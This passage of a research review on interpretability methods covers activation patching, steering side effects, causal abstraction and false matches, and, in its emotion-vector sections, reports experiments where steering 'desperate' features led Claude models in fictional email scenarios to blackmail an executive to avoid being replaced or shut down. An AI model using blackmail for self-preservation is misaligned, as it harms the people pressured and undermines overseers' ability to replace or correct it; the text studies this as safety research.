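To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of a DAS direction. The penalty grows with the distance between each edited activation and the average of natural activations that already have the values the edit is supposed to produce. In an artificial task, training with this penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while the edits still gave the intended output more than 99 per cent of the time. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes left out of the training. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. Grant and colleagues stress that reducing divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does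 not rule them out, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless.

### How often edits use hidden pathways

Researchers normally don't know which successful edits worked by the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by planting hidden pathways in four open models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the test set, and switching them off showed which edits depended on them. The two tasks were choosing "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that" and making a verb agree with its subject.

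Distance from natural activations was a poor indicator that an edit's success depended on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying such edits, where guessing scores 0.5. These edits tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

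DAS readily found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, pathways that pushed neurons outside their usual range accounted for most of the decision in 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes, depending on the model and the type of pathway. On verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1 per cent in GPT-2 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100 per cent to under 5 per cent. But when the researchers also barred DAS from the directions the model actually uses, at least 92 per cent of its remaining successes on that task still relied on planted pathways.

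The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. Liu and Chen reran successful edits while keeping later neurons within the range they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. For standard patching, mean-difference edits and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successes in any model and task relied heavily on out-of-range activity. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on verb agreement, where about 30 per cent of successes relied heavily on such activity when DAS was barred from the main directions.

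This supports Wu and colleagues' doubt that hidden pathways are common in practice, at least for the simplest kind. In models with planted pathways, the same test detected 80 to 94 per cent of the interventions that succeeded by the wrong route when single neurons left their usual range. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, it detected at most 2.6 per cent, so hidden pathways of this kind could be common and still go undetected.

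### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the common assumption that a successful edit proves where a model stores something. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. This form of activation patching adds random noise to the words that name the subject, then restores the clean state at one place in the network. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Researchers assume that a state holds more information about the fact if restoring it recovers more of the lost probability.

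They then used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one weight matrix, to insert a false answer at various layers. If edits worked best where the fact was stored, they should have been most successful at layers with a strong tracing effect for that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

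ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. This weakens the case against causal tracing. It also means that an edit's success at one layer is little evidence that the fact was stored there, since the edit would probably have worked at nearly any other layer.

Tracing and editing also test different things. Tracing identifies which states can restore a fact that the model has lost, whereas editing shows where a new weight can override the fact, and an override may work regardless of where the original answer comes from. Consistent with this, Hase and colleagues found that tracing results did relate to edit success when they made the editing task resemble tracing, by training the model to give the true answer despite a noised subject. Even then, the choice of layer predicted edit success much better.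 Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation for why edits can succeed in a layer that never stored the fact. They show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style weight edit, so such an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway in that layer.

A claim about where a model stores a fact needs evidence from before the fact is edited, such as how removing or restoring an internal state affects the model's recall of it. Someone who only wants to correct the fact can compare edits at different layers without locating it first.

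### Active features that do not steer

A feature can be active during a behaviour, and have a name that fits it, without contributing to it. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic, asked a Claude model for the colour of grass. Two features that looked almost identical were active on the same token. Both were most active on texts about green things, and both directly raised the probability of words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

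The feature that changed the answer connected to later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the other connected to later features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A feature's activity shows that it responds to the input, but its effect depends on which later features use its output on that prompt.

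Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer when suppressed. Another Claude model ranked the features by how likely each was to be the one that did. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature. Its score improved to 0.381 when it also saw which later features each feature connected to, and to 0.355 when it was also given the words each feature promoted. The usual descriptions are therefore little help in predicting which feature will steer. Adding connections helps, but with ten groups the size of the improvement is uncertain.

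In a test described in the same notes, strengthening one of several desperation features in Claude Haiku 4.5 made the model resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down in a fictional scenario, while strengthening the others did not. Without steering, Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. The experiment shows that this feature can produce blackmail when strengthened, but not whether desperation causes blackmail when nobody is steering the model.

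### Side effects

If steering towards X also changes many other things, any of them could have caused Y. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects for 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered along one behaviour's direction at a time, at strengths that did not garble the text, and had another language model score each answer for all 67 behaviours.

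Steering produced a statistically significant side effect in 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs tested, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007 points. The side effects in this study are therefore specific to the steering directions, and a comparison with random directions would not reveal them.

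Steering the smaller Gemma model towards initiative also affected 36 other behaviours. About 64 per cent of the variation in the side effects of steering followed a single pattern, from terse answers to elaborate ones. Someone who steers a model towards initiative and sees more of another behaviour may therefore be seeing a general increase in elaboration. Longer answers alone explained at most 19 per cent of the side effects.

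Steering one behaviour also often affected another without the reverse being true. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. The similarity between two directions therefore cannot reliably predict how steering one behaviour will affect the other, and the best similarity measure explained at most 23 per cent of the variation.

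Standard checks can miss the side effects of steering. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that a steering strength chosen to preserve scores on one set of benchmarks could still damage abilities those benchmarks didn't test.

### Steering that works only on average

Steering can have a positive average effect and still do the opposite of what the researcher intended on many prompts. For example, if an edit raises the target answer's logit by 2 on two thirds of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is +1, but the claim that the edit promotes the behaviour is false for a third of the prompts.

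Real results can look much like this. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that in many datasets steering backfired on almost half of the inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, using 36 multiple-choice datasets about a chat assistant's behaviour and attitudes. They steered with the average difference between activations for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that did not. Steering made the target answer less likely relative to the other one on about a third of the test questions, with a range of 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

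Steering can be unreliable partly because of the answer format. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models favour particular answer labels, such as "A" over "B", even after training on balanced examples. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the activation differences between paired answers pointed in a similar direction, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the average difference. If the differences point in many directions, their average may not represent any one thing the model computes.

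They also used seven styles of prompt to build steering directions from the same examples. Some of the directions were nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet no style worked clearly better than the others. At most one of two such directions can be "the" direction for the behaviour, and the steering results do not show which.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted the prompts on which steering failed into types. In the most common type, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction before any edit. This type made up 30 to 90 per cent of failures, depending on the family of concepts tested. The study attributes these failures to the model not encoding the concept on those prompts. If so, they show the limits of where the model encodes the concept.

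### A control that scrambles the variable

A random direction controls for disturbing the model, but not for the procedure that found the claimed direction. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a stricter control that goes through the same procedure as the claimed variable, at the same place in the model, but with the variable's identity removed. Only the effect beyond this control counts as evidence for the variable. Researchers should also choose the place before seeing any intervention results, run the final test once, and report how much each edit actually changed the activation.

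The study applies this standard to a model's explanations of its own answers. A sentence before a multiple-choice question states that an expert chose a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested mentioned the cue in less than 2 per cent of cases. The question is whether the computation that produces the explanation nevertheless uses the cue. Three common kinds of evidence seemed at first to show that it does:

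| Apparent evidence | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect | Random components from the same layers and of the same kind | Effect 1.85 times the control's, where the rule required 2 |
| Copying states from the answering run changes the explanation run | States from a run whose cue named a different option | A shift of 0.194 with the real cue and 0.189 with the other |
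| A direction predicts which option the cue named, with $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.97 | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels | No model of the three met the standard |

For the direction, Eftekharizadeh defines the share of the effect that the control reproduces as

$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}$$

where $\theta$ is the effect of editing along the cue direction and $\theta_0$ is the effect of the same kind of edit along the control direction. The cue's effect must be reliably different from zero, and the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for $R$ must be below 0.5. The control's own effect must also stay within 0.1 of zero, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue.

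The most instructive failure was in Llama-3.2-3B. Removing a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect of removing the cue direction, with edits of similar size. The cue direction's effect, 0.0028, was larger than that of a random direction matched to the spread of the activations, so by the usual standard it would have counted as a specific causal effect. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the cue direction had no detectable effect, and in Qwen3-8B the one detectable effect was about a ten-thousandth the size of the effect of changing the cue.

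A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard in one kind of test, which replaced the activation's component along the cue direction with its value under the other cue. The effect was 0.00047. However, the edits along the cue direction were nearly 3 times as large as those along the scrambled direction and about 12 times as large as those along the matched random one, so their size could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass but does not treat it as clear evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

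Scrambling the labels is a good control because it exposes effects that the fitting procedure creates by itself. But this study is a limited trial of the full standard, because every effect along a cue direction was below 0.3 per cent of the effect of changing the cue. With effects this small, almost any control would stay within the required 0.1 of zero. The edits also changed only one direction at one token position, and the cue was still available in the prompt during the explanation run. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a failed test as showing only that use of the cue is "not established" for the route tested.

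## From a causal effect to a mechanism

Copying a state from one run to another can show that the state affects the output, but not what the state represents or how later layers use it. To explain this, researchers propose a mechanism by describing an algorithm, with intermediate variables and a rule for computing each one. They claim that certain states in the model depend on each other in the same way as those variables do.

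The theory that makes such claims precise is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, use it as a common language for activation patching, steering, sparse autoencoders and other methods. A researcher assigns separate groups of the network's states to the variables of the algorithm, leaves the remaining states unassigned, and specifies how to translate the values. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every permitted intervention $i$,

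$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $N_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm $A$, and $\tau$ translates the network's states into the algorithm's values. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it.

### Swapping an intermediate sum

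Suppose a model adds three numbers correctly, and a researcher thinks that it adds the first two before the third:

$$S = X_1 + X_2, \qquad Y = S + X_3$$

The claim is that a certain state $h$ holds $S$. An interchange intervention tests this claim. It is activation patching with an exact prediction from the algorithm:

1. Run the model on the base input, 1 + 2 + 3. It outputs 6, and $h$ should stand for 3.
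2. Run the model on the source input, 4 + 5 + 6, and record $h$, which should now stand for 9.
3. Work out what the algorithm predicts if $S$ is 9 and the third number is still 3, which is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the base input again with the recorded state in place of $h$, and check whether the output is 12.

Any output other than 6 would show that $h$ makes a difference, but only 12 fits the algorithm. If $h$ held the final total, the output would be 15. If it held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

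Interchange accuracy is the share of such predictions that hold over $N$ pairs of inputs:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\,y^{(n)}_{\text{network}} = y^{(n)}_{\text{algorithm}}\right]$$

The score needs a baseline. If the variable has two equally common values, the base and the source share a value half of the time, and in those cases the algorithm predicts no change. Swapping a state that no later layer uses would therefore score 50 per cent in a model that answers correctly without the swap.

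Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues work through an example in which every prediction holds. The task is to decide, given two pairs of shapes, whether the shapes match in both pairs or differ in both. The algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to replace the result of one chosen comparison with its result from a source input, and 531,441 ways to replace both results using two source inputs. They set the weights of a small network by hand and confirmed with code that it matches the algorithm in all of these cases. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so its interchange accuracy has to be estimated from a sample.

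### Finding a match and testing one

In a network trained on the same task, the match is harder to see. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that earlier researchers found no groups of neurons that served as the two comparisons, but that rotating the activation space revealed the comparisons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which an earlier section described for a single direction, looks for such a rotation. With $R$ as the rotation and $m$ as a list of ones and zeros that marks which rotated coordinates to swap, the edited state is

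$$\tilde h = R^\top\left(m \odot R\,h_{\text{source}} + (1 - m) \odot R\,h_{\text{base}}\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the algorithm's predicted answer as probable as possible after the swap, while the model's weights stay fixed. Because DAS trains for the very agreement that interchange accuracy measures, the score means little unless it comes from new pairs.

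Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a match the researcher has already proposed. It replaces states with others that are equivalent under the hypothesis. If $h$ holds only the sum of the first two numbers, the model should still answer 6 to 1 + 2 + 3 when $h$ comes from a run on 0 + 3 + 8. States that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can come from any input. But a state with no effect on the output also passes this test, so researchers need swaps that should change the answer too.

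### Validation and identification

Interchange accuracy is a form of validation, because it measures how well one proposed explanation agrees with the model. Identification requires more. The evidence, together with stated assumptions, has to rule out rival explanations. The addition example shows the difference, because an output of 12 fits more than one algorithm:

| What the state holds | Output with source 4 + 5 + 6 | Output with source 4 + 6 + 9 |
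|---|---|---|
| Sum of first and second numbers | 12 | 13 |
| Sum of second and third numbers | 12 | 16 |
| Sum of first and third numbers | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 15 | 19 |
| First number only | 9 | 9 |

Each number in the source, 4 + 5 + 6, is 3 more than the corresponding number in the base, 1 + 2 + 3, so swapping any two of the source's numbers into the base adds 6 to the total. All three algorithms would get a perfect score even on a thousand pairs with equal differences. A single pair with unequal differences, such as 1 + 2 + 3 and 4 + 6 + 9, is enough to distinguish them.

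Even with the better source, we cannot tell whether $h$ holds the sum 10 or the separate numbers 4 and 6, since later layers could do the adding. To find out, a researcher could check whether 4 + 6 and 3 + 7 leave the same value in $h$, or swap only part of $h$. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where in the network each variable is represented.

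### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the rival explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Simpler logic gates can produce XOR in several ways, such as "either but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

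The researchers first searched for circuits by running each possible part of the network with everything else deleted. They found 85 parts that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. In a separate search, they started from just two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched those algorithms' intermediate variables with perfect interchange accuracy. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

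As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit in the first search, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match in the second.

The totals depend on what counts as a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so even two circuits that differ by one dispensable connection count as incompatible. They also required circuits to reproduce only the right answers, not the exact outputs. Stricter criteria would lower the totals, but two different algorithms with perfect interchange accuracy in the same network would still conflict. Choosing the simplest circuit also left more than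 one explanation.

Language models may be more constrained than this network because they use their weights for far more tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates and then levelled off. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not carry over to language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

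### Circuits that change with the sample

Researchers can't list all the circuits in a language model, but they can repeat a search and see whether it finds the same circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. A component's effect varies from prompt to prompt, even when researchers measure it with exact patches. They average the effect over a limited number of prompts and apply a cutoff to decide which components belong to the circuit.

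Because of the cutoff, a small fluctuation in a connection's effect can change the circuit. With a cutoff of 0.100, a connection whose average effect is 0.102 in one sample and 0.098 in another is in the first circuit but not the second. The study used exact patches only for GPT-2 small on two tasks, and gradient estimates elsewhere. It also counted every connection equally, so a stable core of connections may exist even though others vary between samples.

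The choice of measure can also move a component across the cutoff, as the earlier patching example with four measures suggests.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so it searched for each template's circuit separately. A circuit found on mixed templates may be a blend that describes none of them well. The paper also proposes a search method at least as stable under resampling as EAP-IG, a widely used refinement of edge attribution patching. The paper measures stability as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, so two circuits of 100 connections with 80 in common score 80/120, or 0.67.

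Much higher stability is possible, at least in image classifiers. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between repeated runs across 100 image classes. Such stability removes one reason to doubt a circuit, but it doesn't identify a mechanism, because a search can return the same wrong circuit every time.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS allows only rotations of the activation space, but causal abstraction itself allows any reversible map between activations and the coordinates that researchers swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no further limit on the map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that satisfies these assumptions:

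- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough states, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, every input leaves a distinct trace in the activations, so a complicated enough map can in effect identify the base and the source, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce an activation that makes the remaining layers output it. In the addition example, the map itself could add the numbers. Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that this assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. They acknowledge that the third assumption can fail in theory, though it seems to hold in practice.

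They also trained flexible reversible networks to map Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights to an algorithm for the name-choosing task. The two smallest models cannot do the task, but the maps still matched them to the algorithm, and the match was perfect even when the models had random weights. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task.

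Flexible maps also removed apparent evidence about where a network represents information. In a small network trained to compare pairs, interchange accuracy with rotations was much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the comparisons were no longer present there in a usable form. With flexible maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer.

But when Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, interchange accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

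### Limits on the allowed maps

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and build their reply on this weakness. Any map that passes provides control over the network, so they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But people usually want more than an account of one fixed set of answers. A good explanation should also help them predict what a model will do on inputs nobody has tried, or after further training. For example, if a model decides whether a price lies between two numbers, a variable that explains its answers for Canadian dollars should also explain them for Turkish lira.

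They see this as a reason to prefer maps that follow how the model encodes information, and linear maps are a plausible choice. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that encoded a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can. Using only linear maps still assumes that the model encodes the variable linearly, and a search limited to those maps cannot show that this is true.

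The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, compares methods for locating the intermediate variables of proposed algorithms. DAS did best overall, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. But in Llama-3.1-8B, rotations failed on the variable for whether the last digits of a two-digit sum carry a one. The model gets more than 99 per cent of these sums right, so it handles carrying somehow. The benchmark's variables are plausible guesses about what the models compute, so a low score can mean either that the method failed or that the model does not use the variable.

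Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that even linear maps can produce a false match. They start from an algorithm that no competent model of English follows: use a singular verb if the subject is masculine and a plural verb if it is feminine. Suppose that one coordinate of an activation, $g$, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Another coordinate, $n$, makes later layers choose a plural verb when it is above 0, and it is −1 for both words because both are singular. Now describe each activation by the new coordinates

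$$u = g, \qquad v = n - g$$

For "man", $u$ is −1 and $v$ is 0. If we replace $u$ with 1, its value for "woman", and keep $v$, converting back gives $g = 1$ and $n = v + u = 1$, so the model produces a plural verb. Gender appears to control the verb only because the new coordinates combine two unrelated quantities.

The dormant pathways described earlier work similarly, but here the model can use both directions in ordinary text, one for gender and the other for verb number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a false match of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs into groups, another controls the output, and the groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within each. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

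Their experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, with one extra linear step on two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on the carried one in addition problems, where rotations had failed. For example, swapping a "no carry" state from 18 + 11 into the run on 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps usually worked.

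The researchers would have concluded that they had found the carry mechanism if they had relied on interchange accuracy alone. But when they removed the two dimensions they had found with the map, accuracy on the sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. They could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which real carrying would never do. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that other components could have compensated for the removal, but the two results together make it unlikely that the model carries the one this way.

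Plotting the two dimensions provides a further check. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, each prompt already lay in the region that produces its own answer. In the two false matches, the prompts lay in a region where the output doesn't change, and the swap moved them out of it.

Tighter limits on the maps would exclude some false matches. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector, so they cannot amplify a weak signal. But rotations also never lengthen a vector, and they can still produce false matches. Researchers therefore need other evidence as well, such as the effect of removing the state or tests of it on new kinds of input.

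### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers often report a validation score instead of stating the assumptions needed to draw a causal claim from it. For instance, researchers who claim that activation patching has found the circuit for a task assume that the circuit includes every route to the behaviour, that the patches activate no dormant routes, and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour.

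Lin and Liu searched the main texts of ten papers and found no section on identification assumptions. Six of the papers discussed some assumptions, and four stated none. Five treated a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two. In a further audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section.

The figure of 0 out of 30 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, and an abstract can hardly show which sections a paper contains. The ten-paper audit is better evidence of the omission, but Lin and Liu chose its papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so it cannot show how common the omission is. The two coders of the larger audit agreed poorly on how far an abstract disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.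 Either 19 or 26 of the 30 abstracts substituted validation for identification, depending on how one settles the coders' disagreements.

A missing section also does not prove that the researchers ignored the issue. Lin and Liu criticize the study of how GPT-2 small picks a name for not stating the assumption that its circuit includes every route. But the researchers in that study tested something close to this assumption by searching for removals that affect the circuit and the full model differently, and they reported that the circuit fell short.

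Lin and Liu propose that a paper with a causal claim should:

1. say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association;
2. name the identification strategy behind a causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one;
4. test each core assumption, show how the result changes if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain what remains of the conclusions if the main assumptions fail.

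The rule doesn't commit anyone to a particular theory of causation, and authors who make no causal claim can ignore most of it. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could turn into boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from empty ones. The carry example suggests that the rule would be useful, because a paper that listed "the model uses the dimensions our map found" as an assumption would have a reason to test that assumption by removing those dimensions.

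### When rival explanations agree

Perhaps researchers don't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it supports the prediction and control its users want. They point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying entities but predict the same results. An engineer has no reason to prefer one formulation as truer than the other.

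This answer is sound if the rival explanations agree about everything the user plans to do. How closely they must agree depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting inputs into two classes requires only a description that preserves the boundary between them, while steering requires the right group of dimensions and editing a single fact requires its individual elements.

Rival explanations can fit every test so far but predict different results in the planned use. The three addition algorithms are interchangeable for someone who only swaps in 4 + 5 + 6, but not for someone who swaps in 4 + 6 + 9. Likewise, if a model has two circuits that are each sufficient for a skill, either one explains the skill on ordinary prompts, but a developer who wants to disable the skill needs to know about both.

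Joshi and colleagues make the objection in general terms, arguing that success on a test task supports conclusions about the real goal only if it rules out explanations consistent with passing the test but failing at the goal. They cite the example of probes built on sparse autoencoder features that failed when the data changed.

The pragmatic view therefore still requires some identification, though less than identifying a unique mechanism would. A researcher has to rule out only the rival explanations that predict something different for the intended use. This is feasible in the XOR network, because a computer can list the rivals and compare their predictions. In a language model, researchers can compare only the rivals they have thought of, on inputs and edits as close as possible to those they expect in use.

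## States that shift behaviour: emotion concepts, refusal and suspicion of harm

Researchers have read and changed internal states behind three behaviours of chat models: acting on emotion concepts, refusing requests, and giving wrong answers to people who announce harmful plans. All of these changes had large effects, but the experiments support different conclusions. Some show that a state can produce the behaviour, some show that the behaviour depends on the state, and some show how the state acts.

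### Emotion vectors and task preferences

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories (12 on each of 100 topics) in which a character feels that emotion. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. With $\bar h_e$ as the average for emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

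$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$$

Subtracting the overall average removes what all the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. To remove other confounds, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions of greatest variation that together accounted for half of the variance, and projected them out of every emotion vector. The main findings were the same without this step. Projection cannot remove a confound that is specific to one emotion, for example if stories about desperation also tend to be about debt. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that some confounds from the stories probably remain.

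The vectors respond to more than emotional words. If only the dose changes in a user's message about taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector activates more strongly as the dose becomes dangerous. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming text, including a fictional character's. The researchers found no persistent activity that represents the assistant's own mood.

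To test whether the vectors affect preferences, they made a list of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people. They gave the model all 4,032 ordered pairs and recorded which activity's label had the higher logit. They turned these choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. For each vector, they measured how well its reading on an activity predicted that activity's score. Finally, they steered the model by adding the vector at the tokens naming half of the activities, and left the other half unchanged for comparison.

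| Vector | Correlation between reading and preference | Average change in Elo under steering |
|---|---|---|
| "Blissful" | 0.71 | +212 |
| "Hostile" | −0.74 | −303 |

On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gains 212 points will win about 77 per cent of its comparisons with an activity whose rating it previously matched, while one that loses 303 points will win about 15 per cent.

The researchers steered with 35 vectors. The better a vector's reading predicted preference, the more steering with it changed preference in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.85. Correlational and causal evidence do not always agree like this. In Xun's experiments on Pythia models, directions from which a variable could be read almost perfectly usually steered no better than random ones. The changes in preference are also unlikely to come from a general disruption of the model, because steering at the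 same relative strength raised preferences with some vectors and lowered them with others.

However, the 35 vectors are not 35 independent tests. The researchers chose them to cover both positive and negative correlations, and many emotion vectors partly share an axis that runs from unpleasant to pleasant. This axis explains more of the variance among the vectors than any other, though only 26 per cent. If it alone both predicted and shifted preferences, the correlation would be high even if nothing specific to bliss or hostility mattered. Steering at the tokens that name an activity might also change what the activity seems to be. For instance, formatting a spreadsheet could come across as a hostile act without any change in the model's attitude to hostile acts.

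*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B and reports a correlation between reading and steering of 0.962 in size, but with the opposite sign. The post treats this as confirmation of a robust causal structure. The result suggests that vectors made in this way can shift preferences in a small model, but the reversed sign counts against the claim that the shift is in the direction the vectors' names suggest.

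### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes experiments on more serious behaviour. In one, the model handles email for a fictional company and learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does.

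Activation along the "desperate" vector spiked as the model weighed its options and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when it went back to ordinary emails. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the model chose blackmail 72 per cent of the time when steered towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and 0 per cent of the time when steered the opposite way. The paper describes the two vectors as steered together, whereas Anthropic describes an effect for each, with "desperate" increasing blackmail and "calm" reducing it.

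The effects of the other emotions tested were fairly specific. Moderate steering with "angry" increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, so making the model's emotions less negative does not always make it safer.

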